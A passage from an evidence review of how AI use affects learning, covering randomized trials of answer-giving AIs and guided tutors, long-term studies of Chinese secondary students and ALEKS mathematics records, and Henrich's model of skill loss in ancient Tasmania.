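But Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the experiment. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everybody on easy fractions beforehand and based exclusions on those results. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, left 168 people after exclusions.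 Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% against 1%.

The evidence for worse performance is fairly consistent, but the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants also had little reason to try, because their pay did not depend on their answers, and a pupil preparing for an exam might persist longer.

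In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment on adults learning something for work. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. All of the developers had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year, so the AI hindered their learning even though they already had most of the skills that Trio requires.

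AI that gives answers does not always reduce learning, however. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or any other AI, while the rest had only the web and a short reading. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations) and wrote better essays without AI.

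The results may differ from those of the fractions experiments because the tasks differ. Students learning about gene editing need explanations, and more than half of those with access to ChatGPT asked it for them. Students with access also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Students learning fractions mostly need practice, which they don't get if an AI does the problems for them. Motives also differed, because Contractor and Reyes told students that their payment depended on how well they did.

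The largest gain came from a tutor that physics teachers at Harvard built for their own course. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 undergraduates take one lesson with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class designed to keep them solving and discussing problems. Half the students had the tutor first. Oreopoulos and Low summarise the result in *One Click Away* (2026) as roughly double the learning gain with the tutor, on a test taken immediately afterwards. The result is impressive because the class was a good one. But the teachers had written the tutor's material for these particular lessons, and Harvard students probably need less pushing than most.

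### Guided tutors in schools

Trials with ordinary schoolchildren have found smaller gains. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a tutor called NUMI on more than 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). The researchers suspected that the Turkish students had lost interest in their tutor once they realised it would not give them answers. To give their own pupils a reason to understand their mistakes, they set half of them a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on.

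Every pupil spent one class period of about 50 minutes on videos and practice problems. After a mistake, pupils without the AI saw a worked solution, while the AI usually took pupils through the solution step by step. A week later, all pupils took a four-question test without help. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI correctly answered the test question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it. A difference that large would appear about one time in fifteen if the AI had no effect. This was one of several comparisons, but the researchers had a good reason to focus on it, because nearly all pupils reached the first exercise and fewer reached the second. Without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference.

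The rule on its own raised the share of pupils who got three right in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but pupils under the rule did no better a week later, so success during practice was again a poor guide to learning. Oreopoulos said in FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* that he did not want to claim AI would be "the game changer that we hope it is".

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial that compared an AI with human tutors among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Google had trained the AI, LearnLM, for teaching, and Eedi runs a mathematics website where pupils can chat with tutors. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM. They got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after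 a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

The LearnLM Team calls this a clear advantage over human tutors, but the plausible range for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. A human tutor also checked every message LearnLM wrote and changed about a quarter of them, most often because LearnLM was asking more questions than the pupil could stand. Oreopoulos and Low add that the website presented the tutor as human, so the pupils thought somebody was watching. Students may ignore a chatbot's guidance partly because nobody is watching them.

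Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial themselves. For two school years, about 2,500 pupils in 18 middle schools in the same part of Tennessee either had their usual remedial mathematics lessons or spent that time on Khan Academy, a website of videos and exercises, with its guided AI tutor, Khanmigo. The Khan Academy group gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which would move an average pupil up about three percentiles. Earlier research suggests that pupils learn about as much from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without an AI.

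Khanmigo may have added little because pupils hardly used it. Almost all tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which the pupil made a mistake. Of their messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it as a tutor. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutor in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, instead of the intended two half-hour sessions.

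The gains were larger in two African trials. Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, in 11 schools in Ghana. Oreopoulos and Low put the gain at about 0.36 standard deviations. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues ran a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided secondary pupils as they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot. English scores rose by just under a quarter of a standard deviation. In both countries the AI sessions were added to normal lessons, so the extra study time must account for some of the gain.

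Supervised practice may account for much of the learning gain in trials of AI tutors. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes a programme of supervised Khan Academy practice in Indian schools that did not depend on a chatbot. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks.

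### Why some trials found gains and others found harm

The table compares the main trials by what the AI did and what the comparison group had. All results come from tests that students took without AI.

| Trial | Learners | AI | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students | Answer-giving, GPT-4 | Books and notes | 17% lower |
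| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Guided tutor, GPT-4 | Books and notes | Little difference |
| Li, Liu and Ye | 583 students in analytics courses | Answer-giving, ChatGPT | Search engine | 4.18 points lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 American adults | Answer-giving, GPT-5 | No new help | 6 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | Coding assistant | No AI | 17 points lower |
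| Contractor and Reyes | 211 American undergraduates | Answer-giving, mainly GPT-4o | Web and a reading | 3.9 points higher after a week |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard undergraduates | Guided tutor, GPT-4 | Active class | About double the gain |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 American pupils aged about 11 to 14 | Guided tutor with mastery rule | Same software and rule, worked solutions | 3.1 points higher after a week, possibly chance |
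| LearnLM Team | 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 | Guided tutor that humans checked | Human tutors | 5.5 points higher, possibly chance |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 American middle-school pupils | Guided tutor, Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher per year |

The answer-giving AIs mostly did harm and the guided tutors did not, which suggests that learning depends on whether the student or the AI does the work. Differences between students within the same trial support this. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. Contractor and Reyes found that the gain lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write their essays.

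But these students chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners already. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much this can matter. People who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People who said they had never used the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without AI. Leaving the AI unused is very unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. Contractor and Reyes's study also had very few people who delegated their essays to the AI, perhaps seven.

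Randomized comparisons between ways of working with AI are better evidence, but there are few. The Turkish trial is one, despite the difference in accuracy. In another, Kreijkes and colleagues had English pupils aged 14 and 15 study history texts. Pupils who took notes, with or without an AI to consult, later understood and remembered more than those who only questioned the AI. Most pupils still preferred using the AI to taking notes. The result suggests that an AI that gives answers may do little harm if pupils must also do some work themselves.

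The timing of help seems to matter as well. NUMI gave most of its help after a mistake, and the British pupils got a tutor only after a wrong answer, so students in both cases had usually tried the problem first. Liu and colleagues' participants could ask for the answer before reading the question. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people who do this never find out what they can manage alone and that getting answers in seconds makes ordinary effort feel slow.

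Poulidis and colleagues, whom Contractor and Reyes cite, varied when players received tips in a twelve-week chess course. One group received tips automatically at key moments. Another could also ask for tips at any time, and improved less. Khanmigo has the opposite problem, because it mostly helps only when asked and pupils rarely ask. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically beside each exercise, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much pupils wrote to it.

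How well an AI appears to work in a trial depends on what the comparison group gets. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) reported a gain of 17% for people who received ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems and 1.85% for those who received no help. The gain from hints written by human tutors fell in between, and the difference between the two kinds of hint could have been due to chance. A trial can also have no group without AI. In *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, Needleman (2026) describes a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools where every student had the same chatbot and only the order of the problems varied. The trial can show whether personalised homework helps, but not whether the chatbot does.

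The right comparison depends on the child. A child who is stuck with nobody to ask may have no help other than AI, and a guided AI tutor could help her a lot. The daughter's mother could sit down with her, at least in the early years, so the better comparison for the daughter is with human tutors or ordinary practice, where the advantage of AI is small or uncertain.

### How far the results apply to a childhood

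Most of these trials lasted between 15 minutes and a few class periods, and many tested people the same day, which is too short to show whether losses build up. A student who learns less from one lesson because she copied may catch up before the exam, or she may understand less of the next lesson and copy again. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT still did worse on a later test, so some losses last beyond the day of study. The two-year Tennessee trial is long enough, but it is weak evidence about children who get answers from an AI every night, because its pupils used a guided tutor, and not very much.

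The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and even GPT-5, the newest model the trials name, has had several successors. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, perhaps because 3.5 could already do most of the tasks. If so, an AI that gives better answers may not do much more harm to a pupil who copies everything, since she already does none of the work. It could still tempt more pupils to copy, because they would have less reason to check its answers. A better AI tutor might explain more clearly and notice sooner when a child is losing patience.

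Very few of the learners were young children. The trial in Ghana included pupils from the third grade up, but most of the other trials started with students aged eleven or older. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* mentions one promising study of a chatbot for word problems in primary school, and warns that younger children may be less able to question what a chatbot tells them. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a trial of a reading program in American elementary schools. Children used it for only minutes a week. They used it more when human tutors encouraged them to, but their reading did not improve.

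Age matters because the older learners had already learned a lot without AI. The Turkish students had spent at least seven years in school before ChatGPT existed. When Liu and colleagues took the AI away, their participants lost a few points at something they had learned as children, which is closer to the mother's case than the daughter's. The researchers sensibly excluded anyone who could not solve a single easy fraction problem beforehand, since they wanted to study people who could do the task, but this rule would also have excluded a girl who had always left fractions to her assistant.

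## Students who use AI on their own for months and years

In the trials, researchers chose the AI and usually took it away within the hour, whereas students at home pick their own tools and can use them every night for years. Researchers try to measure what this does to learning in two working papers from June 2026, neither yet peer reviewed. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) follows 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten years of records from an American mathematics website.

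Nobody assigned these students to use AI at random, so both papers have to rule out other reasons why users might learn less.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. In June 2025 its education bureau asked the students of nine secondary schools when they had first used generative AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. They mostly used general assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied marks for monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Students collected and handed in the homework online, so the system recorded how long each assignment took.

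Comparing the marks of users and non-users could mislead, because students who take up AI may differ from the rest. Strömberg and colleagues instead compare how each group's marks change over time. Suppose students who started using AI in March averaged 100 in February and 81 in September, while students who never used it slipped from 100 to 99. The users lost 19 points, but they would probably have lost one point anyway, so the other 18 are attributed to AI. The researchers repeat this calculation for every starting month and average the results. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people start at different times.

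The method assumes that without AI, both groups' exam marks would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, but the marks moved together in the ten months before the users started using AI, and differed by only about 0.2%.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The drop in exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off, whereas students in the Turkish trial did worse within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think the Chinese students needed time to learn how to get a general assistant to do their homework, and that a student who has missed one topic learns less from the next.

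Losses took longer to appear in the entrance exams, the Zhongkao for high school and the Gaokao for university. Averaged over all users, scores on both were about 7% lower. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. The delay makes sense because these exams cover several years of work, so a student who first used AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it.

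The entrance-exam results are less certain than the monthly ones. Students sit each exam once, so the researchers can't check whether the scores of users and non-users had been moving in parallel. The two-year figures also depend on relatively few students, since AI use stayed low throughout 2023. A different calculation, which compares students in the same class and adjusts for their backgrounds, gives losses of 23% and 14%.

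### How students used the AI

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students asked the AI, so they inferred outsourcing from how long homework took. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished faster, and they typically got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Half finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers counted as full outsourcing.

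About half of the long-term users had fully outsourced their homework. A fifth of the students had never used AI and many others had only just started, so the share of all students must be below 40%. *the 50 percent problem*, a newsletter essay by a critic of AI in schools, mistakenly applies the 50% figure to all students.

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. They did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and got higher homework marks. Their marks before AI had been close to average, so they were not just the best students. The essay quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued on social media that students who use AI do as well as others or better once study time is held equal. It replies that holding time equal removes the main finding. That seems right, since AI appears to do much of its harm by shortening the time students spend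 practising.

The result also doesn't show that making students spend an hour on homework would fix the problem. Those who took longer may have had stricter parents, or known better how to learn from an AI. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if the second is true, more time alone might not help the others. Strömberg also told the essay's author that only four students ever spent over 65 minutes on homework, roughly the average for a non-user, after more than five months of using AI.

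As in the trials, high practice marks were a poor guide to learning. Students with better homework marks did better on exams if they didn't use AI, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the best homework did worst on exams. Teachers usually saw a student's results in only one subject, where a 20% fall is not very unusual, so they had little reason to suspect a general decline.

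The average loss conceals large differences between students.

| Students | Fall in monthly exam scores after 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|
| Grades 7 to 9 (about 12 to 15) | 24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 (about 15 to 18) | 17% |
| Top third before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third before AI | 16% |
| Boys | 21.6% |
| Girls | 18.4% |
| Up to one hour of AI a week | 5% |
| Five hours or more a week | 30% |

The younger students may have lost more because they were less mature. Teachers instead told the researchers it was because high-school students did more of their work under supervision and used AI more sparingly. Differences in reported hours account for most of the gap between boys and girls. Strong students may have lost more because they had been getting more out of their homework, though the study does not test this.

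Losses also varied by subject: 27% in the social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. The loss in Chinese may be small because students practise the language all day, however they do their homework.

### Whether AI could cause so large a fall

A fall of 20% in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Few effects in education are close to that size. By comparison, *the 50 percent problem* puts American learning losses in mathematics after the pandemic at about 0.25 standard deviations.

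Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging makes the figure look larger. A student who is weak in physics may be good at English, so students' averages over seven to nine subjects differ much less than their marks in any one subject, and the same fall in marks equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22% of the average mark, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 20th. The mathematics figure allows a fairer comparison with other research, and it is still more than three times the pandemic figure.

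The 20% fall in exam scores is also large for the amount of study time lost. Students saved between two and three hours a week on their main homework, or 5% to 6% of the time they spent in class and on that homework. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice teaches more than other kinds of study, that students who skip it learn less in class, and that they probably outsourced smaller tasks too. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure any of them, so other causes are possible.

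Gabriel Demombynes suggests in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* that some of the apparent damage from AI could come from parents' absence. In parts of China many parents move away for work, and their children's marks often suffer. These children may also turn to AI for help. A first smartphone might also confuse the results, since it brings AI, games and videos in the same month, and the background data don't cover phones. But neither explanation would account for the rise in homework marks.

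Strömberg and colleagues also point out that only five students who were not using AI ever had their marks fall as much as the average user's. Demombynes accepts that other shocks cannot fully explain the users' falls and expects such shocks to have played a very minor part, if any. Five is surprisingly few for a group this big, since one would expect illness and trouble at home to cause more falls of that size. It would be useful to know whether marks are as steady in other counties.

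Students gave their starting dates from memory. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody verified that they did. If students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have begun falling before the reported start, and there is no such pattern in the data. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to develop slowly but wouldn't change its final size. Students might also have denied using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 American undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. But if the Chinese comparison group had included many hidden users, its exam marks would have fallen, and they hardly changed.

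The earliest start dates are harder to explain, because some students said they started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT existed and almost a year before Doubao did. Strömberg and colleagues note only that early systems were more limited than later ones, yet they estimate that in early 2023, exam scores five months after adoption were already down by about 25%. Some students may have misremembered the year or counted an older homework app as generative AI. Most users started much later, so the problem with the early dates does not undermine the main result, but it affects the evidence on whether the harm is shrinking.

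### Whether students and schools are adapting

The estimated loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Later users might have differed from earlier ones, so Strömberg and colleagues also followed a single group, those who reported starting in October 2022. The loss shrank for that group too. The researchers conclude that students or teachers may have been learning to cope with AI.

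But the high starting point comes from the students with the doubtful dates. The single group also got older. Only students who were in grades 9 and 12 by 2025 had marks going back to autumn 2022, and in June 2025 they were about to take their entrance exams or had just taken them. The paper suggests that students in those grades take up AI less readily than others because they are busy preparing for exams. Their losses might have shrunk because they were revising hard. If so, younger students could not expect the same recovery until their own exam year.

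Even if each user was losing less, many more students were using AI. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the average exam score of all the county's students by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% in June 2025. *The 50 percent problem* adds that companies now market AI agents that complete students' tasks for them, which could reverse any improvement. The data end in June 2025, so they cannot show whether this has happened since.

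### Word problems and graphs in American records

Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student, worked with four employees of the publisher McGraw Hill, which runs the mathematics website ALEKS. Their main data are 3.2 million records of students learning on the site between 2015 and 2025. ALEKS does not record whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers compare word problems with graphing problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but copying is much more trouble with a graphing problem, which requires her to read a plot and adjust it inside ALEKS.

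This also compares changes, but between kinds of problem rather than between students. A new curriculum or a weaker year group should affect both kinds, while outsourcing should mainly affect word problems, and only after ChatGPT appeared.

Among college students, time spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter compared with graphing problems. Over eleven quarters that compounds to 27%.

| Students | Usual ages | Change in time on word problems | Plausible range |
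|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 10 to 11 | 1% less | 9% less to 7% more |
| Middle school | 11 to 14 | 9% less | 3% to 15% less |
| High school | 14 to 18 | 31% less | 25% to 37% less |
| College algebra | 18 and over | 27% less | 19% to 34% less |

FutureEd reports that the time the two older groups spent on each problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Before ChatGPT, these students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graphs, so the true change may be larger.

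Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students were working faster because they had become more efficient, perhaps because a chatbot had explained the method to them earlier. They looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may take. Time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems when students took the test unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had become more efficient, they should have been faster under supervision too.

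There is less evidence on what students knew. Most questions on the test depend on a student's earlier answers, so the researchers used only the one question in thirty that ALEKS assigns at random, which left 6,698 supervised answers. Compared with graphing problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25%, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. If 80 students in 100 used to answer correctly, that would lower the odds from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75 students in 100. FutureEd reports a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but that would have lowered the odds by more than 60%.

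In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues treat this reversal as strong evidence for their explanation, because a change in the curriculum or the students should have moved both results in the same direction. The reversal is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that practicing with AI caused the supervised decline. If new college students had become worse at reading, they would do worse on supervised word problems but not on graphs, and their use of AI would hide the weakness in unsupervised tests.

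The records of practice and the test results also come from different groups of students. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a particular student who copied in practice later failed a test, and that they infer AI use from the traces it leaves. A study that recorded practice and test results for the same students could settle whether those who copied are the ones who failed, and McGraw Hill may be well placed to run one.

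### How the two studies fit together

Younger students lost more in China, while the youngest Americans barely changed their behaviour. These findings may not conflict, because the Chinese figures describe only students who used AI and the American ones average over all students. Few ten-year-olds may have been pasting problems into chatbots by 2025, even if those who did were losing a lot.

This difference also helps explain why the American losses look smaller. By a standard conversion, a 25% cut in the odds is about 0.16 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 0.84 in mathematics among the Chinese users. If a third of the American students had outsourced their practice and accounted for the whole decline, their average loss would be roughly 0.5 standard deviations. The studies therefore show an effect in the same direction, but the Chinese estimate of its size needs to be confirmed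 elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published such a confirmation, or a comparable long-term study in which students who used AI on their own learned more. The gains that Contractor and Reyes found came from a supervised session and a test a week later. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* mentions a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades, which found that the share of top grades had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT's release in courses with a lot of writing or programming. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gain. This is consistent with students outsourcing homework to AI, but the lack of a comparable gain on exams is not evidence that they know less.

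### Why the next cohort will be harder to study

All the students in these two studies had started school before ChatGPT appeared, and their parents and teachers had learned without AI. Those teachers set the monthly exams, and they knew from their own schooldays what to expect a thirteen-year-old to do alone. If the shrinking loss reflects adaptation, the students adapted around adults who could recognise what they were missing.

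Someone who entered university in the autumn of 2022 could have had ChatGPT for nearly her whole degree and already be teaching. She might have her pupils write in class because she knows every way to outsource an essay. Or she might set easier work because she finds the old assignments hard herself. We can't tell from the present data which is more likely, because they include hardly any pupils with such a teacher and none whose parents grew up with AI.

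The methods will also stop working. Strömberg and colleagues need marks from before a student first used AI, and classmates who never use it. The daughter in the earlier example has no such marks, and by the time she is fifteen, all her classmates may use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues need problems that AI cannot easily do, and they expect AI to handle graphing problems easily as it gets better at reading images and operating a browser. Comparisons between users and non-users also miss whatever affects both groups. If a teacher stops reading homework closely because it is all good, the whole class may learn less, and comparing students within the class will not show that loss.

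An exam board could keep some of today's questions secret and give them to students in 2040, who would answer without AI. The results would show whether those students could do less than students can now, even if all of them had used AI since infancy. But in that case the board would have no unexposed group to help it explain any decline.

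## The Tasmanian case and how a society can lose skills

Researchers have to use archaeology to see what happens to a skill over many generations, and the case they argue about most is Tasmania. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) argues that over about 8,000 years Tasmanians lost a series of useful skills that nobody had wanted to give up. He explains this with a mathematical model in which a skill can disappear simply because too few people are learning it. Other researchers reject both the model and his account of Tasmania.

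Aboriginal Tasmanians are a living people, and some still string shell necklaces as their ancestors did. Europeans long used the tools of those ancestors as an excuse to call Aboriginal Tasmanians primitive. Even the archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supply much of the evidence, wrote in 1977 of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this view. His model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so a group that loses a skill is no less clever than one that keeps it.

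### What changed in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. The sea rose as the last ice age ended, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago it cut them off. The mainland is now 200 km away. According to Henrich, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans began to arrive about ten thousand years later, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian men hunted with throwing clubs, stones and one-piece spears.

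Henrich lists things that Tasmanians had lost or never developed: bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishhooks, tools with handles, barbed spears, fishing spears, traps, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. Wood, skin and string usually rot, so it is often hard to tell which of these they had lost. For much of the list, the argument depends on comparing Tasmania with the mainland.

The best evidence that Tasmanians actually lost a skill concerns bone tools. At Rocky Cape in north-west Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of these tools to make warm clothes, so they may have lost both skills together. Europeans later saw Tasmanians with wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and grease or ochre on their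 bare skin.

Fish are a more doubtful case. Fish bones are common in layers between 8,000 and 5,000 years old and absent from those less than about 3,800 years old, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians refused fish in disgust. Henrich suggests that people tend to find a slimy food revolting if they have never seen anyone eat it, as he did when his hosts in the Peruvian Amazon ate insect larvae. But Everett Bassett has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that this doesn't explain why the fish bones stop while seal bones continue, but he says that his argument does not depend on fishing. An older claim that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire now looks doubtful too.

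Other skills survived or improved. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and people made them from materials from further away. Women dived in cold water for crustaceans, which takes strength and a lot of practice, and Henrich knows of no other cold-climate foragers who did this. He thinks the skills that disappeared were the hardest to copy. One example he gives of a hard-to-copy skill is making bone-tipped arrows, as people did in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The work took 14 steps and seven tools, and a small mistake could ruin the arrow.

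Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools that they no longer needed. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre might protect people from the weather better than clothing, and Harry Allen suggested that fishing was not worth the trouble when seals and seabirds were available. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived on a colder coast with similar food, and still used nets, bows, barbed spears, sewn capes and moccasins. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This comparison makes it hard to blame the climate, but it doesn't show that a small population was the cause, because the two places could differ in many other ways.

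### How a society could lose a skill that everyone wants

In Henrich's model, N people in each generation learn a skill, and all of them try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. They usually fall short of her, most commonly by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. But learners make different mistakes and experiment in different ways, and β (beta) measures how widely their results vary. Now and then, somebody surpasses the expert by luck or ingenuity, and the next generation can copy that person instead.

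Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average in this distribution is 0.577β above the most common value, and the best of N people is typically β × ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The model then needs three steps:

1. The best person in the old generation is β × ln N above that generation's average.
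2. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below that best person.
3. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore β × ln N − (α − 0.577β), or **−α + β(0.577 + ln N)**.

If this is negative, each generation is less skilled than the last. That happens when N is below exp(α/β − 0.577), so the number of learners needed to maintain a skill depends only on the ratio of α to β. The table gives that number for four skills and shows what would happen to each if the number of learners fell from 5,000 to 800. Changes are in units of β.

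| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +2.09 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +1.09 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.09 | −1.74 |
| 10 | about 12,400 | −0.91 | −2.74 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill. He starts from about 4,000 people and leaves out children, one sex (since men and women did different work) and, for the lower figure, older people unlikely to learn anything new. With 800 learners, a skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving while one with a ratio of 8 declined. One fall in population could therefore explain why stone tools improved while other tools disappeared. But the 5,000 in the table is only an example, and nobody has measured α or β for any ancient Tasmanian skill, so the model shows only that a small population could have produced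 this pattern.

The model could also explain why useful skills did not come back. A gifted person might reinvent a fishhook, but if her pupils copied her badly and their own pupils did worse, the skill could vanish again before it left any trace for archaeologists. Skills can also disappear by chance, for instance if the only two people who know how to make something die young. Henrich thinks that if chance alone had been responsible, simple skills would have disappeared as well as complex ones, and useful skills would sometimes have returned.

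As in the algebra example, a skill can be lost without anyone forgetting it. But here the loss is gradual, because each generation learns a little less than its teachers knew. This can happen even when everyone wants the skill, chooses the best teacher and tries hard.

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* includes a program for running the model. With α at 30 and β at 15, skill rises steadily with a hundred learners in each generation and falls steadily with only one. It keeps rising or falling in a straight line for ever, which soon becomes unrealistic, because skill can't fall below zero and presumably becomes harder to copy as it improves. Mesoudi suggests making α grow with average skill to allow for this.

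Children often learn first from their parents, who are seldom the most skilled people in the community. Henrich adds parents to the model by letting learners copy the expert only part of the time. If they do so one time in five, skill changes at a fifth of the speed, but the number of learners needed stays the same. This result generously assumes that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average, since his equation gives no change when everyone copies a parent. If children also lost skill when copying a parent, roughly only those who copied the expert would count towards N. A skill that half the children learned from the expert would then need about twice as many learners in total.

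### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read criticised Henrich's model in 2006, and Henrich replied the same year. The idea spread anyway, and in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) complained that explaining major Stone Age changes by population size had become commonplace. Many of the same people wrote the fullest critique, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016). They argue that Henrich's model and a later one like it work only under implausible assumptions and make predictions that conflict with the evidence.

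They object most to the assumption that everybody copies the best person. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if people copy only their parents or whatever most others do. If people copy at random, it matters only within a certain range. They cite studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich had called his assumption conservative, because if skill declines even when everyone copies the best person, it will decline faster when they don't. That is a good defence of the claim that copying can lead to decline, but it doesn't answer Vaesen and colleagues' objection that without this kind of copying, the decline need not depend on the number of learners.

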